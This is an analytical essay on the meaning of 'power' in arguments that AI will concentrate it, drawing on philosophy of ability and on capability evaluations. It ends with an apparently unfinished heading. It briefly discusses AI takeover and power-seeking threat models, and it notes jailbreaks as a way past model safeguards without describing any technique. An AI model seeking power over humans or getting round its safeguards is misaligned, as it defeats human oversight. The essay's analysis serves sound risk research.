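# What "power" means in arguments that AI will concentrate it: ability, capacity, opportunity and control over others

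## The claim that AI will concentrate power, and the definitions of power behind it

AI-enabled concentration of power is the prospect that advanced artificial intelligence will put an extreme share of economic, political or military power in the hands of a few people. Writers on AI risk usually distinguish it from AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power for themselves, though the distinction is not always clear. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers only cases where humans end up holding the power, but Hadshar acknowledges that many scenarios would involve some of both. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

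How likely AI is to concentrate power depends on the technology, on politics, and on what "power" means. People who warn of this concentration define the word differently, and some use it in two senses within a single argument.

### The argument in five steps

Anyone who wants to carry out a large project today needs other people to do the work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. 80,000 Hours adds that the leader of such a project also has to convince them that it is good, or at least acceptable. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 framework for policymakers, Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always relied on a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Ordinary people have likewise kept a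 stake in their societies because somebody had to do the work, buy the goods, serve in the army and enforce the law.

The worry is that AI will end this dependence. In its simplest form the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems come to do most of the work for which firms, governments and armies now need people.
2. A few people control those AI systems.
3. Those few can then get done, without anyone else's labour or consent, what used to take the cooperation of very many.
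4. Everyone else loses the leverage they had because others needed them. They gain nothing by striking, refusing orders or withdrawing their cooperation.
5. So the few hold power over everyone else.

The first two steps are forecasts. In support of the second, Stead and Hobbs note that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing. Those three companies still employ many people, but 80,000 Hours thinks that number may shrink as companies replace staff with AI. The profile also describes a faster route to the second step, in which one developer automates AI research and pulls far ahead of its competitors.

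The third and fourth steps are claims about what follows from the forecasts. Hadshar argues that if machines did all economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would lose their effectiveness. Elections might well continue, but a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would no longer have a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, productive and content.

### Carlsmith, Weber, Stead and Hobbs, and 80,000 Hours

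The usual definition of power in the literature on AI takeover comes from Joseph Carlsmith. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines power as roughly "the type of thing" that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money and control of computing or energy technology both count. The definition suits his purpose, which was to explain why AI systems with unrelated goals might all seek the same things. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes would both do better with more computers. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still describes power as something valuable to agents whose goals differ. That paper challenges the forecast that AI systems will seek power, but its objection does not affect the definition.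 It argues that an agent may not pursue something useful to it, since agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one.

Carlsmith's definition treats other people only as part of the environment, so even a castaway alone on an island has more power with an axe than without one.

Stead and Hobbs note that people mostly use "power" to mean control, authority or influence over others. They define it more broadly, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". Their source is the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the likelihood that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) treats Weber's definition as the classic formulation of power as something one person exercises over another.

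Stead and Hobbs change Weber's idea in two ways when they borrow it. They leave out his condition that the actor is in a social relationship. They also treat resistance as only one of the circumstances in which an actor may get its way, whereas in the English text they quote, the actor's will must be able to overcome it. Someone who gets what she wants without opposition therefore has power on their definition, but on Weber's she has it only if she could also have overcome opposition.

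80,000 Hours does not define power in one line but uses two notions of it. One is the power to "get stuff done", which includes earning money and carrying out large projects, and which automation might concentrate. The other is political power. In the extreme case, a handful of people would "make all of the important decisions" about the future. Hadshar notes that the first does not guarantee the second, since laws and institutions might restrain a group that had nearly all of the power to get things done, and excellent AI does not by itself put anyone in charge of a government. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country on earth would not meet her standard for extreme concentration, because no single government today makes all of the important decisions.

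Stead and Hobbs draw the line elsewhere. Extreme AI-driven power concentration, as they define it, has three components:

- **Acquisition.** AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, for example through exclusive access to the best models, through control of the chips and data centres, or because the actor was already placed to profit most from AI.
- **Disempowerment.** The actor uses this power to disempower a majority of people severely. It may do so politically, economically, by force, or by shaping what they know and believe.
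- **Entrenchment.** The result hardens into a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

The second component is open to doubt. Stead and Hobbs write that harm results only after the actor exercises its power, yet they define power as an ability, which an actor can have without using. People living under a ruler who could crush them at any moment might reasonably consider themselves disempowered already, even if he has so far left them alone.

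The third component adds a step that the simple argument lacks:

6. The few can keep their power against any later attempt to contest or reverse it.

Stead and Hobbs also put the redundancy of human labour under this heading, as one of the ways power lasts once acquired. In the five-step argument, the same redundancy appears earlier, at step 4, as part of how the few gain power over others in the first place.

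### A researcher who cures a disease

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) asks what it means for AI systems to gain power and for humans to lose it. One of his examples is a researcher who develops a cure for cancer and becomes rich from it. Suppose that her money comes from a prize and that she publishes the method, so no patient depends on her for treatment.

On Carlsmith's definition, she has gained power, because money helps with almost any objective. The patients have gained power too, because they can do more now that they are well. Stead and Hobbs would also have to count her as powerful in one respect, because she secured an outcome she favoured. On Weber's definition, perhaps nobody has gained power. Nobody resisted the cure, and she may be no better placed than before to impose her will on her neighbours. In the terms of the 80,000 Hours profile, she can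 get more done but doesn't make more of the important decisions.

She could use the prize money to hire people or finance a politician, or she could have kept the method secret and decided who received treatment. Any of these might give her power over others, but each would be something she did in addition to curing the disease.

*Power-to* is an agent's power to bring about outcomes, whether or not other people are involved. The researcher's prize and the castaway's axe each give their owner more of it. *Power-over* is one agent's power to determine what another does, gets or believes. An officer has it over soldiers who follow his orders, and a doctor with the only supply of a drug has it over her patients.

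Both ideas are much older than the debate about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces power-to back to Thomas Hobbes, who in the seventeenth century defined a person's power as his present means of obtaining some future good. The philosopher Hanna Pitkin defended this usage by noting that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". The standard references for power-over are Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Theorists still dispute whether power-over is a kind of power-to or a separate concept.

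### What a definition has to do here

Some theorists think people will always disagree about how to define power because they study it for different purposes. One response, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to judge a definition by how well it serves the task at hand. Here, the task is to check whether the steps in the argument that AI will concentrate power follow from one another.

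For that purpose, a definition must at least get the clear cases right. A dictator whom everybody obeys has power, even though he meets no resistance and may seldom need to give an order. A definition that counted only victories over open opponents would imply that the most secure dictator has the least power. Weber's wording avoids this because it concerns what an actor is in a position to do.

The definition must also let us compare amounts of power, because "concentration" is a claim about shares. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, built a formal model of power-seeking and concluded that one cannot always rank an agent's options by the power they offer without knowing something substantive about the agent's final goals. For example, whether a shipping fleet or a television network gives someone more power depends on whether that person wants to move goods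 or win elections. Ranking is easier at the extreme, because an actor who can do everything its rivals can do, and more, has more power whatever its aims. Tarsney also finds that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Claims about extreme concentration may therefore be easier to state precisely than claims about a modest shift from one group to another.

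The political theorist Iris Marion Young would have rejected talk of shares of power, because she thought power is a relation between people, not something they possess in larger or smaller amounts. She held that power is widely dispersed in modern industrial societies and that domination persists anyway. If she was right, measuring how much power each person holds will miss some of the ways in which people are unfree. Her objection has less force against the prospect of AI concentrating power, however. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument, some forms of domination may be accurately described as power concentrated in a few hands. A society in which a few people no longer need the rest would be a good candidate for that description.

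Finally, the argument must use "power" in the same sense throughout. Step 3 is about what the few can get done, which is power-to, while Step 5 is about power-over. A reader who sees only the word "power" may not notice the change. Both senses also occur in Carlsmith, where a footnote defines a form of power-to and the premises concern AI systems that seek power over humans.

Bales shows how this slip can invalidate an argument about AI takeover. The argument starts from the premises that gaining power over others leaves them with less power, and that AI systems will gain power. If the second premise is about power-to, as Carlsmith's definition implies, it doesn't follow that humans will be disempowered, just as it doesn't follow from the researcher's new wealth that the cancer patients lose power. Bales also argues that power-to can lead to disempowerment, for instance when one party takes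 scarce resources that others rely on, or uses what it has gained to acquire control over them. But each of these possibilities needs a separate argument, which step 4 must provide in the concentration argument.

### A country with a firm, an army and a public

An imaginary country makes the distinctions easier to apply. A firm there has few employees but commands AI agents (software systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that together do the work of a million people. Its data centres are in the country. The government has an army of human soldiers, and an order has no effect unless they obey it. The public votes in elections. Much of the country's work, such as in ports and hospitals, still has to be done by people, so a general strike would disrupt the country.

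The firm's power-to is enormous, since its agents match two-thirds of the workforce that runs Amazon. It is less obvious whether the firm has power over anyone. The government can refuse to repeal a law that the firm opposes, and if the firm ignores the law, the government can send soldiers to the data centres, provided the soldiers obey. Voters can remove the government, and strikers can close the ports to both the firm and the government. Real disputes between AI companies and governments have already begun, and Stead and Hobbs regard a recent one, between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as a warning shot.

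Step 2 is true of this country, at least if the firm's few managers control its agents. Step 1 is true of its office work but not of its ports or army. Step 4 has not happened, because soldiers and dockers can still refuse to cooperate and their refusal matters. Step 4 would be much closer if the government replaced its soldiers, and the ports their dockers, with machines that ran on the firm's software. The public could still vote, but the government would rely on an army supplied by the firm to enforce the result.

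## Possibility and ability

Someone in the imaginary country might warn that the firm "could end up ruling" it. The warning might mean only that this could happen, or it might mean that the firm is able to make it happen. English uses "can" and "could" for both. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, illustrates the first meaning with hydrangeas that can grow in a certain place and a statue on a ledge that can easily fall. But when we say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in under ten seconds, we are talking about an ability.

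*Possibility* means that something could happen, whether or not anyone can make it happen. Ability requires more than possibility. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, imagine a darts player, Jo, who needs a bullseye to win. Jo's small daughter Susie, who seldom even hits the board, offers to take the throw because she "can" hit the bullseye. It is possible that she will hit it, but Jo would be unwise to hand over the dart, because Susie is claiming the ability to hit it and her record gives no reason to believe that she has it.

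### Kenny's darts player and pack of cards

The philosopher Anthony Kenny turned this contrast into an argument about logic. Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, took up the question of whether ability obeys the same formal rules as possibility. Write ◇X for "it is possible that X". Two of the rules are:

- **X → ◇X.** If X happens, then X is possible.
- **◇(X ∨ Y) → (◇X ∨ ◇Y).** If it is possible that X or Y happens, then it is possible that X happens or it is possible that Y happens.

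Philosophers usually explain possibility in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. Something is possible if it happens in at least one of them. The actual world is one of these worlds, so whatever happens is possible. In any world where "X or Y" happens, X happens or Y happens, so if "X or Y" is possible, then X is possible or Y is possible.

Both rules fail if ◇ means "is able to". The first says that whatever happens is possible, but a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime and be unable to repeat it, because he never had the ability. The second says that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. Kenny's counterexample uses a pack of cards, which we can assume is shuffled and face down. I am able to pick a card that is either red or black, since any card will do, but I am not able to pick a red card on request, or a black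 one.

The card case is a stronger objection than the darts case to the view that ability is a restricted kind of possibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains, someone who holds this view can answer the darts case by giving up the rule that X implies ◇X, because some respectable systems of logic do without it. The rule about "or", which the card case challenges, is harder to give up because it is a theorem even of K, the weakest of the standard logics of possibility. Kenny concluded that "ability is not any kind of possibility".

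Philosophers still disagree about whether a darts player who hits the bullseye by luck was able to hit it. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, holds that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion, however lucky the success. It sounds contradictory to say that Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but that she can't hit it. Suppose she hits it once in a thousand throws. Mandelkern puts the probability that she will be able to hit it on her next throw at 0.1%, and the people he informally polled agreed. If ability required control, which we know Susie lacks, the probability should be zero.

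This is good evidence about the word "able", although it comes from one philosopher's intuitions and an informal poll. It does not show that ability is the same as possibility. From the fact that Susie could hit the bullseye, Mandelkern infers only that she *might* be able to. Likewise, showing that the firm could end up in charge establishes at most that it might be able to take charge. Mandelkern also does not think that one success proves a general ability, the kind a good player has from one match to the next.

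### An action that works however the rest turns out

The logician Mark Brown answered Kenny in *On the logic of ability* (1988). He kept the possible worlds but changed how an ability claim uses them. I am able to bring about X, on his account, if some action open to me would ensure X, even though it leaves much else unsettled. Each action goes with a cluster of worlds, which are the different ways things might turn out if I took it. In symbols, with C standing for such a cluster and w for a world:

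Able(X) ⟺ ∃C ∀w ∈ C: X is true at w

An agent is able to bring about X if X is true at every world in at least one cluster, whereas X is possible if it is true at even one world.

Brown's account gives the answers that Kenny wanted. The bad darts player has no action whose cluster contains only hits, so he lacks the ability even on the day he gets lucky. In every world in the cluster for drawing a card, the card is red or black, but it is red in only some of those worlds and black in the others. Brown also has a weaker notion, "might bring it about that X", which requires only that some world in the cluster be an X-world, so the darts player might bring it about that he hits.

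The essay *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012) shows that Brown's definition has an odd consequence. Susan, a good shot, has the last Tasmanian tiger in her sights, so she is able to bring it about that the species is extinct. Extinction entails that every *other* Tasmanian tiger is dead, so on Brown's definition she is able to bring that about too, though those tigers died through no action of hers. One remedy is to count only outcomes that would not have happened anyway. A definition of power needs some such condition, because without one it would imply that everybody has power over the past.

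Brown's account also depends on which actions we count as open to the agent. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan discuss a grid of a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. Lizzie can press any button, but only once, and she doesn't know which one wins. Pressing the right button would ensure that she wins, yet we hesitate to say that she is able to win. In another version, she is in a falling plane, where one button switches on the autopilot and the other ninety-nine ignite the fuel. If she told the crew that she could turn on the autopilot, they would be right to blame her for saying so.

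Schwarz distinguishes *effective* from *transparent* ability. His character Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. She has the effective ability to open it, because she can dial the number that happens to be right, but not the transparent ability, because she can't open it just by deciding to. He thinks this distinction also answers Kenny's examples. I have the effective ability to draw a red card, because I can pick up a card that is in fact red. I lack only the transparent ability, and Schwarz argues that an analysis in terms of possible worlds can account for that too, provided that lucky successes sometimes don't count.

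The difference between Maisy's two abilities matters more for judging power than who is right about the logic. Some sequence of messages that the firm's agents could send next week may be enough to put the firm in control of every ministry. If nobody at the firm can find that sequence, we have no more reason to fear the firm than the safe's owner has to fear Maisy. Better AI could change that by working out which of the actions already available to the firm would succeed, without adding any new ones.

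### What the agent would do if it tried

An older, conditional analysis of ability goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore. Its simplest form is that an agent is able to do X if and only if it would do X if it tried. Jaster recounts in *Agents' Abilities* (2020) that both philosophers wanted to show that people might have been able to act otherwise even if earlier events determined everything they did.

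This account handles Susie's case well. We have no grounds for saying that she would hit the bullseye if she tried. But she could say the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", which is at least as unusual for a small child, because she would succeed if she tried.

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who imagined being offered a bowl of sweets and having a pathological aversion to the small red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take a red one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to make that choice, so he is unable to take one. The conditional gives the wrong answer because it concerns a situation in which he does choose to take one, where the aversion no longer stops him. Similarly, a man in a coma is unable to go for a walk, but he would go if he tried, since he would have to be awake to try.

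The conditional can also be false when a person seems to have the ability. If a good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses, it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, yet he seems to have been able to. A defender can reply that he had the general ability to hole such putts and lacked only the specific ability to hole this one in his actual circumstances at that moment.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan repair the conditional by saying that an agent can do X if there is some "practically available" action that would lead the agent to do X if the agent tried it. Suppose a freak gust blows a golfer's shot off course. He was still able to make the shot if he only had to aim further right. Lehrer can't take the red sweet, because taking it isn't available to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that availability is itself close to ability, so the analysis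 relies on part of what it should explain.

Reluctance, however, differs from Lehrer's aversion. In an example from Mandelkern and his co-authors, John tells Ann that he isn't able to come to dinner because he is going to a film. Ann replies that of course he is able to, since he need only skip the film. Managers who say that their firm "can't" seize power because its charter forbids it are in John's position, at least if they could disregard the charter. If they instead found the idea so repugnant that nothing could induce them to try, then perhaps they would be unable to do it. But the public would still want to know what the firm's agents could accomplish under managers with fewer scruples, and "what would happen if they tried?" is the right question for that purpose.

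### Ability as a matter of degree

Brown's definition requires success in every world of a cluster, which is more than we usually require to call someone able to do something. The golfer, for example, can't ensure that his ball goes in. In a simplified version of Jaster's solution, an agent is able to do X if and only if the agent does X in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which the agent intends to do X.

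The golfer passes this test because he would hole nearly all such putts, and one miss hardly lowers his success rate. Susie fails it because she hits only once in a thousand tries. On this test, ability comes in degrees, so a golfer who holes 95% of his short putts is better able to hole them than one who holes 60%. How high the proportion must be depends on what is at stake. We might say that a friend can park a van after seeing her do it four times out of five, but no airline would say that a pilot can land a plane on the same success rate. The test does not by itself solve the problem of Lehrer's sweets, since it covers only situations in which he intends to take one.

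Whether someone is able to do something depends on which situations are relevant. Jane is fit and has ridden a bicycle for years, but somebody has stolen hers. She is able to ride if the relevant situations include ones in which she has a bicycle, but not if they include only situations like her present one. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a good court will seem very able or barely able, depending on how much bad weather we include.

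Schwarz objects to building a wide range of situations into the meaning of ability. Usain Bolt had the ability to run 100 metres in under ten seconds, even though he could do it only in a few rather special conditions, and not when he had just woken up, had just eaten or was sitting in an aeroplane. Jaster's formula can accommodate this if we count only the situations in which he is warmed up and on a track, but then whether he has the ability depends mostly on which situations we choose to count. Schwarz himself warns of a pianist who can play only in a dark, quiet room below freezing. It would be misleading to tell someone who needs an entertainer for a children's party that this man can play the piano.

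This does not make an agent's abilities depend on who is talking about them, because Jane's strength and the location of her bicycle are the same whatever anyone says. People who disagree about whether she can ride may have different situations in mind, and they can settle the matter by saying which ones they mean.

### Three ways the firm could end up ruling

The firm could come to rule the country by accident. A banking crash brings down the government, no party can form another, and officials ask the firm to govern because its agents still work. Its managers did not plan this and could not have brought it about.

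Or the managers might have a reliable plan that would put them in charge whether or not the soldiers obeyed the government, the dockers went on strike or the voters objected.

Or their plan might work only if nobody resists. They might announce that the firm's agents will now issue the government's orders and hope that everyone complies.

A risk estimate should cover all three, since the public would end up under the firm's rule in each case. It has to include how likely the managers are to try:

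P(firm rules) = P(tries) × P(rules if it tries) + P(does not try) × P(rules if it does not try)

The accident belongs in the last term. If we leave it aside and suppose that the managers have a 2% chance of trying to take over the country and a 90% chance of succeeding if they try, the risk is 1.8%. A rival firm with a 60% chance of trying and a 3% chance of succeeding if it tries poses the same risk, even though the first firm is very able to take over the country and the rival is hardly able to. Similarly, a firm with scrupulous managers might have enormous power and pose almost no risk.

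A claim about the firm's power is therefore about how it would fare if it tried, not how likely it is to try. Even a 90% chance of success doesn't tell us enough. One plan might succeed nine times in ten whatever the army does. Another might always succeed if the soldiers stay in their barracks, which is 90% likely, and always fail if they come out. A forecaster may treat these plans alike. But if the firm's power over the country means getting its way despite resistance, as in Weber's definition, we must also consider situations in which the soldiers come out, where the first plan still succeeds nine times in ten and the second always fails.

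Almost anyone, including the firm, is able to rule if nobody resists. A postman, for example, could rule the country if every soldier, official and voter obeyed him.

The government might not be able to guarantee its own survival either. Every plan open to the government may leave some way for the firm to win, while every plan open to the firm leaves some way for it to lose. In Brown's terms, neither side is able to secure the outcome it wants. So evidence that nobody can be sure of stopping the firm is not enough to show that the firm is able to take over.

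## General ability, capacity and opportunity

Anna is a concert pianist sitting at a tuned piano. Ben plays as well as she does, but he is on a ship that has no piano. Clara has perfect pitch, quick hands and a good piano in her living room, but she has never had a lesson. It is natural to say that Anna can play a Beethoven sonata, that Ben can in one sense but not in another, and that Clara can't, although she could have learned.

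Anna and Ben share a *general ability*, which is what an agent can do in suitable conditions, even if those conditions are absent now. Only Anna has the *specific ability* to play, which is what an agent can do in its actual conditions. Ben lacks the *opportunity*, meaning the outside conditions (access, tools, absence of obstacles, other people's conduct) that let someone use a general ability. Clara has the opportunity but not the general ability. She does have a *capacity*, the potential to acquire an ability. Many writers use "capacity" more loosely. In *Power*, the political theorist Lukes (2021) calls power a capacity but means what an agent is already able to do, so Clara's talent would not count.

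Ben could play within minutes of reaching a port with a piano. Clara would need a willing teacher and years of lessons, and she might give up. Capacity therefore depends on outside conditions too, and some people are much closer to acquiring an ability than others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers treat specific ability as general ability plus a further condition, such as opportunity. Others start from specific ability and define general ability as having the specific one across a certain range of circumstances. On the first view, opportunity can't be the only further condition, because the agent must also be in a fit state to act. If Anna falls asleep at the piano, she keeps her general ability to play and the piano is still in front of her, but she can't play until she wakes up.

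### Morriss on ability and ableness

Peter Morriss applied this distinction to politics in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, first published in 1987. He calls general ability "ability" and specific ability "ableness". Lukes accepts the distinction but finds the words artificial, and uses the terms "context-transcending" and "context-bound" ability instead.

Morriss cares about such distinctions because people ask about power for different purposes, and an answer that serves one may be useless for another. The purposes he names are practical, moral and evaluative.

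The practical purpose of identifying who has power is to get others to do things for us, or to avoid what they might do to us. Morriss cites the political philosopher Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. An intelligence officer who needs a document by Friday wants to know which officials can get it as things stand, while an officer cultivating contacts for a future crisis cares more about what those officials could do in a wide range of circumstances.

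The moral purpose is to decide who is responsible for what. People can escape blame for a disaster by showing that they had no power to prevent it. Suppose that a strong swimmer watches a child drown from behind a locked gate. She has the general ability to rescue a drowning child but lacks the specific ability to rescue this one, and that excuses her unless she locked the gate herself to avoid having to help.

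The evaluative purpose is to judge a society. Skilled workers in a town without jobs keep their general abilities but lose the specific ability to earn a living, so a survey of only their general abilities would not reveal the problem. Morriss thinks people's powerlessness is grounds for condemning a society if they would have had more power under different arrangements, whether or not anyone intended the harm. *What is Power?*, a set of study notes from 2023, quotes his example of a man locked in a room, for whom it makes no difference whether a person or the wind shut the door.

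Lukes objects that landlords who discriminate and corrupt officials often keep people powerless on purpose, and that we call powerlessness an injustice rather than bad luck because we believe somebody could relieve it. Morriss is right that a person is equally powerless whether or not anyone intended it, but someone who wants to escape that situation needs to know who could change it.

Moral and evaluative questions thus tend to be about specific ability, while practical ones may be about either kind. Pamela Pansardi, another theorist of power, has questioned whether we need both notions. Morriss (2012) replies in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that she has not shown his distinction to be redundant. One good reason to keep it is that obstacles affect the two kinds of ability differently. Lukes points out that my context-bound ability is greatest when nothing stands in my way, whereas my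 context-transcending ability is greater the more obstacles I could overcome. If the voters in the imaginary country stopped opposing the firm, its specific ability to get its way would immediately grow, but it would be no better at overcoming opposition.

Barry thought that ableness was not power, because power involves overcoming resistance and ableness grows as resistance fades. According to *What is Power?*, Morriss replied that a powerful person does not become powerless just because nobody chooses to resist. That is true of a dictator who could crush a revolt, but less convincing for the postman who could rule if everybody obeyed him, since he would lose that specific ability as soon as they changed their minds.

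### Whose money, and whose obedience?

To judge an agent's general ability, we imagine the agent in other conditions, so we have to decide what it keeps when its conditions change. The strictest answer is that it keeps only its internal properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "narrow" abilities, which two exact internal duplicates must share. A duplicate of a billionaire pianist would play as well as the original but would not own her money, so this test treats musical skill as part of the person and money as part of her circumstances.

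The strict test is not much use for comparing power, though. If money is only an opportunity, a beggar and a billionaire have the same general ability to buy a newspaper company, because either could buy it given enough money. Lukes avoids this result by taking an agent's existing resources as given when he asks which obstacles the agent could overcome. That is sensible for most purposes, because the billionaire would still have her money in most of the situations in which she might want to buy something. It would be a mistake when asking what she could do after a court froze her accounts. For a firm, we have little choice but to take some resources as given, because without its money, machines and contracts, hardly anything is left of it except its legal registration.

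Even then, what someone can do with money depends on how much others have. A bidder with a million dollars can outbid rivals who have half a million each, but not a rival who has two million. In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), the political scientist Keith Dowding describes the power of money as relative to its distribution.

Soldiers' obedience to a commander is harder to classify. It seems to be part of his opportunity, since other people's conduct is, but some commanders are better than others at getting soldiers to obey. We can separate the two by imagining him with different troops. If his judgment and manner could win over an unfamiliar regiment, then getting soldiers to obey is one of his general abilities. If his present soldiers would obey anyone of his rank, and would ignore him once he was dismissed, their obedience comes from his office.

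Menge, in *The role of power in social explanation*, gives a reason to think that we can never leave the soldiers out entirely. He considers whether the ability to use force, access to resources or collective acceptance could give an agent a stable power, independent of particular social conditions, and concludes that none of them can. A commander's force, for example, is only as dependable as the people who apply it for him. If machines obeyed whoever held the password, their obedience would be more like money, because the commander could take it with him to another post and a thief could steal it.

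### Sen's capabilities

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen faced a similar problem in deciding how to judge people's well-being. He developed an approach based on their capabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines as what people can do or be if they choose, such as being well-nourished, getting married or travelling. Realised capabilities are called functionings.

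According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen did not think that income or possessions could stand in for capabilities, because people differ greatly in their ability to convert the same resources into functionings. Suppose three pianists each receive enough money for a piano. One has arthritis, one is a woman whose government forbids women to perform, and one lives on an island so damp that every piano soon warps. The money does not enable any of them to give a concert. In the literature, such conditions are called "conversion factors" and are divided into personal, sociopolitical and environmental ones.

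A capability in Sen's sense therefore requires both ability and opportunity. In a passage quoted in Ingrid Robeyns's *The helicopter view* (2014), Sen writes of a person's "actual ability" to do what she has reason to value, which puts his capabilities close to specific ability. AI researchers mostly use "capability" for what a model can do in suitable conditions, which is general ability. While Ben is at sea, he has the capability to play the piano in their sense but not in Sen's.

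Dowding argues that Sen's capabilities reduce to individual power, and that Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness matters for measuring capabilities. If so, a person's capabilities are what they have the power to do or be. This is easy to accept for travelling or giving concerts, but less so for being well-nourished. A patient whom nurses feed through a tube is well-nourished without doing anything herself. Lukes would say she has a "passive" power, like the power of starving people to recover when they receive food. Dowding's reduction seems to need passive powers of this kind, which are very different from the power to make anyone provide the food.

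The difference matters to the argument that AI will concentrate power. A government that ran on the firm's machines might give everyone better food, education and medical care than before. Its citizens' capabilities would then have grown, even if they had lost all their leverage to make the government keep providing these things.

### One model under two levels of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds. Fable is generally available, but its safeguards block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen what passes between user and model. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and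 only vetted people and organisations may use it directly.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, shows what the model's safeguards allow. A Fable user can search software for vulnerabilities, but if she asks for an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability to break in, the safeguards redirect her request to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. At launch, Mythos was available only to a set of organisations in the United States.

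Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they have the same general ability to write exploits. Fable is like a pianist whose piano somebody has locked, because the barriers are outside its weights. Training can also put an obstacle inside a model by making it refuse, like the aversion that stops Lehrer from taking a red sweet. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did, so someone with access to it can't necessarily get it to do everything it has the skill to do.

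People also differ in general ability and opportunity. If two equally skilled security engineers work at different banks, and Anthropic has vetted only the first bank, both engineers have the general ability to write exploits by hand, but only the one at the first bank has the opportunity to use Mythos. A clerk at that bank who has a login but knows nothing about security has the opportunity without the ability. With most tools, the opportunity alone would be no use to her, just as Clara's piano is no use to Clara. But a player piano would let Clara produce music she can't play herself, and Mythos might likewise do for the clerk what she could not do herself. Who has access to a tool therefore matters more when the tool supplies more of the skill.

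Anthropic could remove the barrier for anyone it chooses, because it holds the weights and can run the model without safeguards, as it does in some of its tests. An excluded user would have to find a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which suggests that finding one is hard but does not prove that none exists. The US government can also restrict access. Its export controls applied to the earlier Mythos 5, and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version, records that the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. A vetted bank can therefore use Mythos only while both Anthropic and the government allow it. If an agent's general ability includes only what it would keep in most situations, the model is part of Anthropic's general ability but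 not the bank's.

### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests an AI system on a range of tasks under chosen conditions and records how well it does. On Jaster's account, ability is a success rate, so the score estimates how often the system succeeds in situations like those in the test.

The conditions testers choose can change a score even when the model stays the same. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 55.8%. The two have identical weights, so the gap does not show that Mythos is the better coder. Anthropic explains that the safeguards sent some of Fable's tasks to Opus models, which probably lowered its scores. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable received a zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened. That zero reflects what a member of the public could get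 done with Fable, but does not show whether the model had the skill to do the task.

Anthropic tests one version of the model, Mythos, without safeguards to find the model's "underlying capabilities", and another, Fable, to find out what ordinary users will get. The Mythos tests estimate general ability, and the Fable tests come closer to estimating specific ability.

A high score of either kind does not by itself show that anyone has power in the world, because the testers supply much of the opportunity. In one trial, Anthropic gave Mythos open-source protein-design software and asked it for molecules that would bind to twelve targets. Nearly half the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Without the software and the laboratories, the same general ability would not have given anyone a working molecule.

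Tests may also leave out the people who could resist. In an evaluation of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Real voters can ignore a campaign, complain about it or start one of their own. Even a test on real voters would have measured only the model's ability. We would still have to ask who controls the model, and whether that person could use it outside the test before a court or a rival intervened.

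### Capacity and forecasts

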